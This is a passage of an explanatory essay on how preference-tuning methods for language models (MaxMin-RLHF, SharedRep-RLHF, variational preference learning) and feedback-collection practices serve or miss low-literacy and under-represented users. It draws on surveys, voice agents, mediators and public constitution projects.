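The second stage tunes the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest average reward. As training proceeds, a different group may become the worst off and take over. In symbols, the tuned model $\pi$ maximises

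$$\min_u \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. This rule ignores the size of each group. In the earlier calculation of benefits, where the long text was worth nothing to low-literacy users, MaxMin-RLHF would choose the short reply even if 95% of users were literate.

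Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model and three pairs of groups with opposing tastes. They compared it with ordinary training in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one. On average, the model tuned with MaxMin-RLHF gave better answers than the untuned model 57% of the time by the smaller group's standards, compared with 45% after ordinary training. The larger group also did slightly better, at 57% compared with 55%. These averages come from only 50 test prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results.

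The worst-off group is hard to identify because only differences in reward affect predicted choices. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged, but the group would appear better off, and training might neglect it. A developer therefore has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, which comparisons alone don't provide.

### Very small groups

The quality of a group's reward model is limited by the judgments it is trained on. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the MaxMin-RLHF experiments with smaller and smaller minorities. They found that MaxMin-RLHF came close to treating the two groups equally only when the minority supplied roughly 20% or more of the data.

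Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups want some of the same things. It learns a common set of traits from everyone's judgments, then uses each group's own judgments to estimate how much that group cares about each trait. For instance, literate and low-literacy users both want correct advice about a benefit, so the model can use the 950 judgments from literate users to help learn what correct advice looks like. It then needs the 50 judgments from low-literacy users mainly to learn how much brevity matters to them.

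The researchers compared the two methods on film reviews and school maths problems. For the reviews, the minority wanted text that was positive as well as short. For the maths problems, the minority wanted detailed explanations and the majority wanted brief ones. The table gives the minority's average score for the tuned model's answers. A model trained with the true preferences scored 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the maths.

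| Minority share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was tiny. On the maths problems, it hurt slightly once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because there was then enough data to model the group separately. MaxMin-RLHF's maths scores also vary without a clear pattern, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. Mukherjee and colleagues told the algorithm which group each judgment came from and calculated the preferences with formulas, which makes the task much cleaner than it would be with people.

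### Inferring what one user wants

Both of these methods produce one model for everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows with a short calculation why adapting to the user can do better. In the benefit example with equal groups, the best single answer is the short one, which 55% of people prefer. A model that gave each group its favourite would satisfy 80% of literate users and 90% of low-literacy users, or 85% overall. The paper also notes that the usual single reward is a good assumption only if the people who supplied the judgments represent the intended users.

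Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This helps wealthier students a little but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

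Siththaranjan and colleagues call the student's income "hidden context", because it affects the judgments but the reward model never receives it. Their method predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range can show that people disagree about the Pell Grant answer, but not which students want it.

Variational preference learning (VPL) is meant to fill that gap. Natasha Jaques, one of its developers, explained it with a very similar example of a student looking for financial aid, according to GeekWire's *University of Washington researchers craft method of fine tuning AI chatbots*. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes the full method.

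VPL adds an encoder network, which takes a few comparisons made by one user and summarises that user's tastes as a list of numbers, $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an input along with the prompt and the answer, so it can score the same answer differently for different users.

Training adjusts both networks to predict each annotator's choices, with a penalty that keeps $z$ close to a common default unless the comparisons support a different value. The system does not need data on a student's income. If she picks the Pell Grant answer in a trial comparison, and students who made that choice in the training data also preferred other answers about aid, the chatbot can start giving her answers like those.

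In the researchers' language experiments, each new user answered two to eight questions from a fixed set, and GeekWire reports that four are enough. The encoder can also select the questions that best distinguish between kinds of users. In simulated robot tasks, selecting questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

Poddar and colleagues simulated two types of user, one that always preferred the more helpful answer and one that always preferred the more honest answer. On pairs where the types disagreed, an ordinary reward model based on GPT-2 was right 50% of the time and VPL was right 75% of the time. With four types, the figures were 53% and 61%. When the researchers reversed half of a user's answers at random, so that they carried no information, VPL did about as well as the ordinary model. A user who skips the questions can therefore expect roughly the same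 responses as the average user, which for a low-income student would include little about the Pell Grant.

### New users and new types of user

VPL is designed for new users, but its tests covered only new users whose tastes matched a type in the training data. Suppose every student in the college chatbot's data was wealthy, and they differed only in whether they liked long or short answers. A low-income student then responds to four questions. If none of them concerns money, her responses look like those of a wealthy student who likes the same length. If one does, the encoder's training data has no example of what such a choice implies. The encoder will probably place her near one of the types in that data or near the default, and in either case the reward model was not trained on data from anyone who wanted answers about aid.

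VPL can also fail for well-represented types of user. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL on newer models and found that the reward model often learned to ignore $z$. The encoder then gave every user the same summary, and the system acted as an ordinary single reward model. With four types of user, this happened at every setting they tried. On Llama 3.1 8B, VPL's accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 57.4% for a plain reward model.

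As a remedy, Kim and Kim invent an opposite for each annotator, who makes the reverse choice every time. They train the encoder to give the two opposite summaries, which it can't do if it treats everyone alike. Accuracy rose to 62.2%, but the model still mispredicts more than a third of choices by simulated users with simple, consistent tastes. Kim and Kim also concede that users may find it a burden to compare answers before getting any help. The burden is greatest for people who read with difficulty.

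Another successor, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), learns a fixed set of basic reward functions and describes each person as a mixture of them:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_k w_{u,k} \, \phi_k(x, y)$$

A few comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights $w_{u,k}$, and the researchers report results separately for users who were and weren't in the training data. The model can handle new combinations of familiar tastes. For example, if some annotators liked brevity and others liked formality, it can serve someone who likes both. But it can't serve a taste that none of the basic functions captures. If no annotator listened to answers read aloud, training is unlikely to produce a function for how easily a listener can follow them, and no set of weights will create one.

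### Simulated people

If a group is missing altogether, a developer might ask an AI model to answer as its members would. This costs little and doesn't risk anyone's privacy. Berber and Oğuztüzün, in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, created 5,000 "villagers" with ages, incomes, schooling and other traits drawn largely from US Census figures. Each villager supplied preferences about responses to ten everyday problems, such as money worries and family conflicts. They used the resulting 50,000 preference pairs to tune Llama 3 8B, then had another copy of the model judge how well answers from before and after tuning matched each villager's choice.

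More educated villagers gained slightly more from the tuning. Each unit of education was associated with an extra improvement of 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.001). This effect appeared only for social problems, where it was 0.0019. Income made no detectable difference. The type of problem mattered far more, with answers to social problems improving by 0.075 less than answers to financial ones.

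With 50,000 observations, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The significance test shows that the pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance among these villagers, but it doesn't show whether real people with little schooling would share it. The same family of models generated the data, learned from them and marked the results. Berber and Oğuztüzün found a similar pattern when they removed or shuffled the profiles the judge saw, which makes it less likely that the judge was just reacting to the profiles. They agree that someone still needs to check the villagers' preferences against those of real people.

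A more basic problem with simulating low-literacy users is that the model reads every answer without difficulty, even when it plays a villager who left school at twelve. It can predict that such a person would prefer short words, but it never loses its place or gives up halfway through, so it can't show which sentence would make her do so.

### Whose judgments models resemble

A model's own judgments may also be closer to those of some groups than others. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) studied four small Llama and Qwen models on four datasets of potentially harmful messages. They focused on cases where a model gave a message a rating that none of the message's human annotators had chosen. They used the model's uncertainty in these cases to build a profile, the "ghost annotator", and compared it with similar profiles of real people.

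Only one dataset had a good balance of annotators from around the world, so everyone in the comparison came from it. The researchers took the quarter of these annotators whose profiles were closest to the model's and calculated what share of each demographic group it included. If models resembled all groups equally, that share would be about 25% for every group. When the researchers built the model's profile from any of the other three datasets, the share was lowest for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, at about 22%, and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, at about 29%.

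The young African men were the largest of the ten groups compared, with 169 annotators, so a shortage of them in that dataset can't explain the result. Lai and colleagues suspect that the models' original training text contains too few African views of what is offensive. If so, recruiting more annotators would not be enough to correct the problem.

The differences are modest, though. The results are almost identical for all four models across the three datasets, which the researchers take as a sign of a shared bias. But these twelve results are far from independent, because every comparison used the same human profiles, each reduced to three numbers. When the researchers built the models' profiles from the balanced dataset itself, young African men were the least similar group for only two of the four models. The study was also about offensive messages and didn't ask the models to imitate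 anyone. It gives a reason to distrust a model as a neutral stand-in for people everywhere, but it doesn't measure how well a model can imitate a particular group when told to.

Simulated users may also vary less than real ones. Lai and colleagues cite work by Sarumi and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues in which models given diverse personas still struggled to produce answers as varied as people's. In the benefit example, one low-literacy user in ten prefers the long text, perhaps because a daughter reads it to her. A model told to play a low-literacy user may pick the short reply every time. The simulated data would then leave out people who differ from their group's typical member, who were already missing from the original feedback.

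Adding more simulated people doesn't help. When 5,000 real people each misjudge something in their own way, many of their errors cancel out, but if one model misrepresents what farmers want, all 5,000 of its simulated farmers will tend to share the error. The large sample will then make the result look more certain than it is.

### Simulation as a rehearsal

Simulation is easier to defend as a way to test methods before using them on people. A researcher who invents the users knows exactly what they want and can check whether an algorithm finds it. Mukherjee and colleagues could measure how far each method fell short for a 1% minority only because they had set that minority's preferences themselves. Kim and Kim could tell that VPL had merged four types of user because they knew there were four.

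A developer who plans to collect judgments from low-literacy users could rehearse the study in the same way. It could build in a 10% preference for the long text, generate judgments from 50 or 140 simulated users, and see how often the analysis recovers that figure. It could also test what happens if a third of them misunderstand the question, or if the people recruited read better than the rest of the group. Trial runs might expose a confusing instruction, or a pair of answers that differ in too many ways at once, before anyone pays an interviewer to travel to a village.

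Simulated users need only be plausible for these uses, but they must be accurate if a model is trained on their preferences. To check their accuracy, a developer has to ask real members of the group some of the same questions. Most of the evidence for the group-specific methods also lacks this check, because MaxMin-RLHF, SharedRep-RLHF and VPL all learned the preferences of invented users. Poddar and colleagues say they had to create their own because no large, realistic dataset of diverse users' preferences existed.

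## Collecting judgments from people the usual tasks exclude

Even with reweighting and simulation, researchers still need real low-literacy users to judge AI answers, and the usual written comparison task won't work for them. Most of the evidence on alternatives comes from related projects that recorded speech, ran surveys or gathered facts about local food. These projects did not ask people who read little to compare AI answers, but they met many of the same difficulties.

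### Finding people and earning their trust

CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centres, reports that women in Kenya do most of the farm work but are 15 to 25% less likely than men to have access to digital climate advice. Fewer women own phones, data is expensive, and social norms affect how women use technology. A project that recruits raters through an app will start with the same gap.

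In *Recognizing Every Voice* (2025), Joshi, George and colleagues set out to test speech recognition on rural women in Uttar Pradesh who speak Bhojpuri, a language related to Hindi. They recruited in person, and health workers the women already knew helped explain the purpose of the recordings, the pay and how the researchers would store the data. Few of the women had smartphones, so they recorded on coordinators' phones. The mobile signal was poor, so the researchers moved the sessions to village health centres. They collected 64.8 hours of speech from 277 women.

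Many projects depend on mediators like these health workers, local people who connect a data project with the community it wants to hear from. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) documents what mediators did for World Wide Dishes, which gathered details of 765 dishes from 106 countries. Even the mediators' own social media posts brought in few contributions, so they messaged friends and relatives one by one. A mediator in Nigeria thought people trusted her because she had organised free AI classes in Lagos for over six years.

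Mediators also made it easier to take part. They asked for a website that worked on slow mobile networks and for WhatsApp groups instead of mailing lists. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where some contributors could not get online, a mediator filled in the form for them. Mediators interpreted what people sent in, for example by explaining that cooks make the same dish with cassava in one region and maize meal in another.

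This help can distort a dataset. A mediator's friends tend to resemble the mediator, and nine of the eleven people who wrote the account of World Wide Dishes are machine-learning researchers. Very few people may represent a country. On the project's public leaderboard, Nigeria's 103 dishes came from 22 contributors, but Algeria's 85 came from four and the Philippines' 33 from one. A developer who counted only dishes, or only judgments, would miss this. Nigeria was at the top of the leaderboard, but a mediator with local knowledge noticed something it didn't show, that few entries came from the Hausa, one of the country's three largest ethnic groups. The mediator asked a Hausa acquaintance to spread the word.

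When a mediator fills in a preference form for a contributor, the mediator's own choice could replace the contributor's. Filling in the form is fairly harmless for questions such as which utensils go with a stew. One warning sign would be that a mediator's contributors agree with each other far more than people elsewhere do.

### Explaining the technology

Mediators for World Wide Dishes noticed that contributors could read the translated consent form but didn't understand it. The form came from a university ethics process and used terms such as "cookies". The organisers wrote a short version with a link to the full text. People who cannot read would need to hear the explanation, and an interviewer could ask them to say in their own words what will happen to their recordings.

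Unfamiliarity with AI also affects the judgments themselves, as Raman (2024) argues in the thesis *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*. The thesis introduced CALMA, a method for finding out what a community thinks makes a good answer. In an early round of the pilot study, some participants labelled parts of a model's answer "summary", "introduction" or "conclusion". These labels describe the answer without judging it, which suggests the participants had not understood the task. The labels improved after the researchers changed the participants' training. The participants were fluent in English and had used language models before, so people who have never seen a chatbot will probably need more help.

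Examples make a task clearer but can also suggest ideas to participants, as the researchers who interviewed American non-adopters found. CALMA reduces this risk by teaching the task with examples from an unrelated subject. Before a session on farm advice, for instance, people could practise by comparing two sets of directions to a wedding.

### Choosing the questions and the standard

Earlier speech collectors had found that people give short replies about their daily lives when simply asked to talk. Joshi and colleagues visited villages to choose four useful subjects (farming, health, government schemes and finance), but began sessions with easier ones such as festivals and home decoration. Once the women were comfortable, they answered questions or acted out scenes, such as asking about a government scheme.

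Acting out a scene is a promising way to collect requests from people who have never used a chatbot, because they don't have to imagine what a chatbot is for. However, the researchers chose the scenes, so the recordings can show how a woman would ask about digital payments, but not whether she would have raised the subject herself. The researchers also prepared 11,746 sentences for participants to read aloud, a task unsuited to women with no schooling.

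CALMA gives people more control, because they choose both what to ask and how to judge the answers. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe its four stages in *CALMA*:

1. Participants learn how the AI model will be used and practise describing what they notice in an answer.
2. They talk to the model about whatever they like within that use.
3. They label the values they see in its answers, then group similar labels together.
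4. They meet to define the qualities that matter most and illustrate them with real answers.

In the pilot study, a group of 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a group of 15 professionals in India each listed criteria for an AI history tutor for Indian high-school students. Both lists went well beyond general terms such as "helpful" and "harmless". The Indian group wanted the tutor to challenge false assumptions in a question and not to prescribe a way of thinking. The MIT group wanted answers to match the user's reading level, which would matter a great deal to users with low literacy.

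The discussions also exposed differences that a vote would hide. Both groups used the label "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the Americans focused on race and culture. Averaging everyone's ratings of bias in the answers would have combined these different concerns into one score.

The final lists partly reflect how the meetings went. Six Americans met in person, while 12 Indians met by video and lost time to technical problems. The researchers did not train a model on the criteria, so nobody knows whether doing so would improve its answers. Labelling also requires a lot of reading and writing. In a spoken version, an interviewer could play an answer, ask what was good or bad about it, and play back people's comments for the group to discuss. Soni and colleagues warn that group discussions can silence people with less power, and suggest smaller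 sessions, like the separate group meetings in the Bangladesh water experiment.

### Playing answers aloud

Listening to answers takes longer than reading them and requires more memory. At 150 words a minute, a 200-word answer lasts 80 seconds. Hearing two answers takes nearly three minutes, and hearing four, the number Meta's annotators compared, takes more than five. A listener can't glance back at the first answer and may favour the last one she heard.

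Suppose that only 10% of low-literacy users really prefer the long explanation of a benefit to the short reply, but 40% of them choose whichever answer they heard last, regardless of preference. If the short reply always comes last, 6% choose the long one. If the long one always comes last, 46% do. Random ordering gives 26%, which puts the short reply ahead but makes the preference for it look much weaker, shrinking the difference in reward from 2.20 to 1.05.

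Playing the answers in random order is therefore necessary but not enough. Shorter answers, a replay button and a pause after each answer would also help. An interviewer could avoid much of the memory problem by asking about each answer separately, for example whether the listener could follow it and what she would do first.

The speaking voice can also influence which answer people choose, so both answers should use the same voice. In the survey described next, community health workers chose the voice for the most elaborate versions. They listened to five synthetic Hindi voices and picked the one that sounded closest to local speech and best suited to sensitive questions.

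### A survey of 315 women

In *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, Maurya (2026) compared six ways of asking the same ten questions to 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. Of these women, 82% had at most primary schooling. The questions began with age and education and ended with menstruation, contraception and who decides whether to have another child.

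| Method | How it worked | Women | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | A volunteer read the questions aloud and wrote down the replies | 60 | 46% |
| Web form | Text on a phone, with optional audio | 60 | 51% |
| Web voice | A synthetic voice asked, and the woman tapped a reply | 45 | 68% |
| Phone voice | A synthetic voice asked, and the woman replied aloud | 60 | 74% |
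| Respectful phone agent | Added polite greetings, slower speech, reassurance and reminders that she could skip questions | 45 | 83% |
| Respectful agent with listening cues | Added sounds such as "hmm" and familiar forms of address | 45 | 89% |

In the table, the differences between paper and web form, between the two plain voices, and between the two respectful agents could be due to chance. The clearer gains came from moving to a synthetic voice and then from making that voice more respectful.

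A volunteer read every question aloud, so difficulty with reading cannot explain the poor result for paper. Women may have been reluctant to discuss contraception with someone local and more willing to answer a voice on the phone. If so, people might also be more willing to admit to a machine than to a neighbour that they didn't understand an answer. But the survey did not test this explanation, and the respectful agents had another advantage. They reassured a woman or asked again when she hesitated or gave a vague reply, while the volunteers with paper forms followed a fixed script.

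The volunteers are also the main weakness of the comparison. Each of the 21 volunteers used one method with 15 women, and Maurya assigned the methods by convenience instead of at random, so a method could look good because it had friendlier volunteers or easier villages. Maurya found no significant differences between volunteers who used the same method, but three or four volunteers per method are too few to rule such differences out. Four volunteers used paper and three used the most elaborate agent. Even a result in which all three did better than all four would occur by chance one time in 35 if the method made no difference.

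The survey measured how many questions women answered but not the quality of their answers. A woman who agreed with everything to end the call sooner would count as a complete success. Under the same measure, so would an annotator who always chose the second of two AI answers.

Neither the women nor the health workers knew that the voice was an AI model. Maurya feared that explaining this would cause confusion, and acknowledges that not telling them limited the women's informed consent. The study also had no formal approval from an ethics board. A project that asks people to judge AI answers could hardly hide the AI, so its participants might be less open than these women were.

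Across all six methods, only 27% of the women answered the tenth question. The questions became more personal as the survey went on, so the low response rate could reflect embarrassment, fatigue or both. Sessions for comparing AI answers should probably be short, with the order of the comparisons varied so that the same ones don't always come last.

### Recording what people say

After a listener chooses, the project has to record the choice correctly. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026), by a team mostly from Digital Green, describes the recordings farmers send to the organisation's services. Background noise from wind, machinery and televisions is common, and a relative or adviser often talks while helping the farmer use the app. An error in transcribing the name of a crop, pest or chemical can change the whole question. Word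 error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, doesn't reflect this because it counts every wrong word equally.

Asking people to compare two answers avoids much of the difficulty, since the listener only has to say "first" or "second" or tap one of two pictures. The phone agents in Maurya's survey checked whether each reply matched one of the permitted options and asked again if it didn't. But this check would also accept a reply from a relative answering for the listener. To find such cases, a project could keep the audio and have someone listen to a sample for other voices.

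Reasons are harder to record than choices. Bhojpuri has no established transcription industry, and Joshi and colleagues' transcribers typically transcribed only 20 minutes of speech in a six-to-eight-hour working day. At that rate, one person would need about 194 working days to transcribe all 64.8 hours. A second person also had to check the text.

Speech recognition could not yet replace the transcribers. A recogniser trained on existing Bhojpuri recordings got 33.8% of words wrong. The researchers then recorded about 25 to 30 seconds of speech from each of 100 women and used a speech synthesiser to generate 100 hours of Bhojpuri in similar voices. Together with real and synthetic Hindi, this reduced the error rate to 29.1%. The method takes very little time from women who have little to spare. The synthetic speech can help a recogniser learn how rural women sound, but it doesn't contain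 their own views, because the words came from websites and from sentences that GPT-4o wrote and Google Translate translated.

Ordinary quality checks can also remove the people a project set out to reach. *The Human Labour of Data Work* points out that data-labelling companies may treat a shared account as a sign of fraud, although many households share one computer. The Bhojpuri speakers, who recorded on phones belonging to a few coordinators, might have failed such a check.

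### Paying for time

World Wide Dishes did not pay its contributors. Some mediators were uneasy about asking friends and relatives to work for nothing, so they approached fewer people. Many contributors still wanted to help make AI work for Africans, but a project that relies on that motive will mostly recruit people who already care about AI and have time to spare.

Pay varies widely among projects. CALMA paid $17 an hour, and Meta paid at least $28 for Community Alignment. Karya, an Indian organisation that gives rural people paid language work on their phones, has offered about $5 an hour, far above typical local wages. A good rate compensates people for the work they miss and the phone credit they use, but it also gives a village leader more reason to pass the job to his relatives.

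Wages for listeners would be a small part of the cost. If a group is almost evenly split between two answers, estimating its preference to within five percentage points takes about 385 judgments. At three minutes each, that is about 19 hours of listening, or $96 at $5 an hour. Mediators, travel and transcription are likely to cost much more.

Paying people for their time would also be safer than paying only for accepted judgments. Joshi and colleagues' quality checkers accepted only recordings that were clear and relevant to the prompt, which makes sense for speech data. But if an AI company paid only for accepted judgments, people who understood neither answer might hide their confusion and pick one at random, and the developer needs to know that they were confused.

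### Training a model or testing one

Small collections are usually more useful for testing a model than for training it. If 300 low-literacy listeners each compare an answer from an old model with one from a new model, the result will be accurate to within about six percentage points. That is enough to show whether an update has made answers much worse for them. The same 300 judgments would be a tiny part of a training set, where they would need heavy weights to have any effect. World Wide Dishes used its data to test for bias in the text and images that AI models produced.

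Community projects have collected other kinds of data on a much larger scale. Masakhane is a volunteer research network across Africa, founded to improve machine translation for African languages. Aya, a project led by the AI company Cohere, had collaborators in 119 countries and produced a dataset of 513 million text items in 114 languages, most of them converted or translated from existing datasets. These projects help models understand more languages, and the evidence on dialects suggests that many errors begin with misunderstood language. But example texts do not show which of two answers a person with little schooling would prefer.

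Soni and colleagues suggest that developers use CALMA's criteria to instruct human annotators or AI judges. Developers would still need to check the resulting judgments against the community's own, because a human or AI judge given the rule "match the user's reading level" may be wrong about what that level is.

### Surveys, radio and stories

A developer can also learn from judgments that people make outside AI projects. IDinsight, a research organisation, has studied how people weigh health programmes against programmes that raise incomes. It did this for GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Wein (2026), in *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology*, reports that GiveWell uses the results directly in its models, which inform its spending. Wein wants similar research on what people expect from AI in areas such as health care.

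An interviewer can ask such questions aloud, and people can answer them without knowing anything about chatbots. A developer could learn from the answers whether advice should put safety ahead of cost, but not whether a particular explanation is clear. Standard questionnaires can also leave out what matters locally. According to Wein, Kenyan researchers found that a leading theory of moral values consistently missed a value centred on community.

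Radio can supply the questions that are missing from chatbot logs. Farm Radio International, a Canadian nonprofit, receives thousands of voice messages from African farmers each week. *Using automatic speech recognition to transcribe voice messages from African farmers* explains that the nonprofit has been unable to use them all because each transcriber must know both the farmer's language and English or French. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI, 2026) has worked with the nonprofit on Longa, a tool that transcribes, translates and analyses the messages. Longa covers Luganda, spoken mainly in Uganda, and Bambara, spoken mainly in Mali. It is 10% better than existing models at recognising Luganda radio speech.

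IFPRI's *Listening at scale* (2026) presents local radio as a guide to farmers' concerns. Messages to radio stations come from people who may never open an AI app, and nobody had to explain AI to them first. However, callers respond to the subject of the programme and are probably more confident than people who only listen. Their messages also don't judge AI answers, but a developer could use them to build a realistic set of questions, then ask other farmers to compare AI answers to those questions.

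Stories might preserve more of what people mean than a choice between two answers does. Anthropic and the research group Geodesic have trained models on stories and other documents about how an AI assistant behaves, before the usual preference tuning. The models misbehaved less afterwards, although some results with the most advanced models have been mixed. AI models wrote most of these texts, but people could write or tell their own. A farmer might describe an adviser who began by asking what the farmer could afford, and the model would learn from the whole account.

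The idea is still a proposal and has practical problems. Automatic transcripts of Bhojpuri stories would be poor training material because nearly three in ten words would be wrong. A few hundred stories could have little effect among millions of other documents. People may also tell a visitor the stories they think the visitor wants to hear.

### Whether the answers reflect real preferences

All of these methods assume that people have preferences to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many feedback answers don't reflect a settled preference. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and interpret the same words differently. If feedback answers have the same problems, collecting them from a more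 representative sample may still produce only noise.

Researchers found that when PRISM participants scored nearly the same thing more than once, 20% of the pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to identical material, and judged that 57% showed no real preference and 32% showed one formed on the spot. The last two percentages describe only the inconsistent cases. Some of the inconsistency may come from PRISM's design, since participants saw answers from several models together and may have scored each one relative to the others.

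In PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful various requests are, most ratings changed little when a request was reworded, but a substantial minority depended on the wording. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to another version of it.

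For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. This shows inconsistency doesn't cancel out, but it doesn't prove the filtered verdicts are better. Filtering may have removed careless answers, a more lenient point of view, or both. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves the reward model.

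Asking a question twice is an easy way to estimate how many people are guessing. A person who guesses between two answers will change her choice half the time when she hears them again. If 15% of listeners change their choice, and people with real preferences never do, about 30% are guessing. The interviewer should swap the order of the answers the second time, because otherwise someone who always picks the last one will look consistent. Rewording the question can also reveal people who are responding to a particular phrase.

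These checks can't detect a consistent misunderstanding or a wish to please. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A woman who always picks the longer answer because she thinks an educated visitor would approve will also pass every check. To detect these problems, a project could ask some people to explain their choices and let others choose by phone, with nobody else in the room.

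Non-users may be especially likely to form opinions on the spot, because they have had no reason to think about how an AI model should talk. They can more easily say whether they understood an answer they have just heard, and an interviewer can check this by asking them to repeat the steps in it. Questions about understanding are therefore a safer place to start than questions about tone or values.

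Developers should be careful about discarding inconsistent answers from this group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency among annotators, so it would be wrong to assume that less educated people are unreliable. But those annotators could all do a written task. In a spoken task, a person may change her answer because she couldn't hear the recording or had forgotten the first reply, and a filter for inconsistency would then remove her because of a fault in the task.

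## Who decides what the collected judgments change

A low-literacy listener may say clearly and consistently that she wants shorter answers, and the developer may still leave the model unchanged. Her influence depends on how much authority she has. People who only supply data provide judgments or recordings for a purpose someone else chose. People who are consulted can comment on that purpose or on the model's rules, but the developer can ignore them. People with authority share in the decision and can refuse.

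*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) rates participation on a four-step scale: consultation, inclusion, collaboration and ownership. It places ordinary RLHF on the lowest step in every respect, because the developer sets the goal and annotators can usually only rank pairs of answers. PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment recruited more widely but gave participants little more authority. Red teaming, in which outside specialists try to make a model misbehave, ranks slightly higher on this scale when the specialists discuss their findings with the developer, though the developer still decides what to fix.

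Masakhane, the African translation network, is close to the top of the scale. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how over 400 people from more than 20 countries organised themselves online, voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between roles, from translating to building models. They controlled their own project, but not what companies later did with the results. Participants needed internet access and spare time, which many absent users lack.

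### Rules written with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write a constitution, the list of principles used in Constitutional AI. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted online on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could then add their own.

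The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. People who had read about chatbots but didn't use them could still take part. Moderators also removed statements too badly phrased to understand, though they rewrote statements where they could. Both steps are reasonable ways to get usable rules, but they disadvantage people with little schooling.

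Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the shares of the groups that agreed with it:

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2})$$

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agree, the score is 0.665 and the statement fails, even though over 80% of all participants support it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the formula is stricter because it gives each opinion group something like the veto that residents had under the Bangladesh rules.

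The veto protects only groups that the software detects. Suppose 5% of participants read with difficulty but vote much like everyone else on most statements, so the software divides them evenly between the two groups. They all reject one statement that 90% of the other participants support. Agreement in each group is then 85.5%, the score is 0.73, and the statement passes.

About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version emphasised impartiality and accessibility more, and one of its principles was to prefer the answer that is "most easily understandable". Low-literacy users can therefore benefit from a rule that other people wanted for their own reasons.

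Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and maths, and the one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers did not test whether that model's answers were easier to understand. They also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) found that such a measure was still missing the following year.

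The experiment had little visible effect on the models Anthropic released. According to Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, the company adopted only one of the public's principles, which concerned disability rights. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), does not mention the experiment. The constitution thanks Anthropic staff and external reviewers, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Abiri's claim that it also incorporates none of the experiment's lessons is harder to establish, because the public and the company already agreed on many ideas.

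OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a broader consultation, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each prompt. They could explain their choices in their own language but had to read English. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate public support for the rules, since the model had also learned from human preference data.

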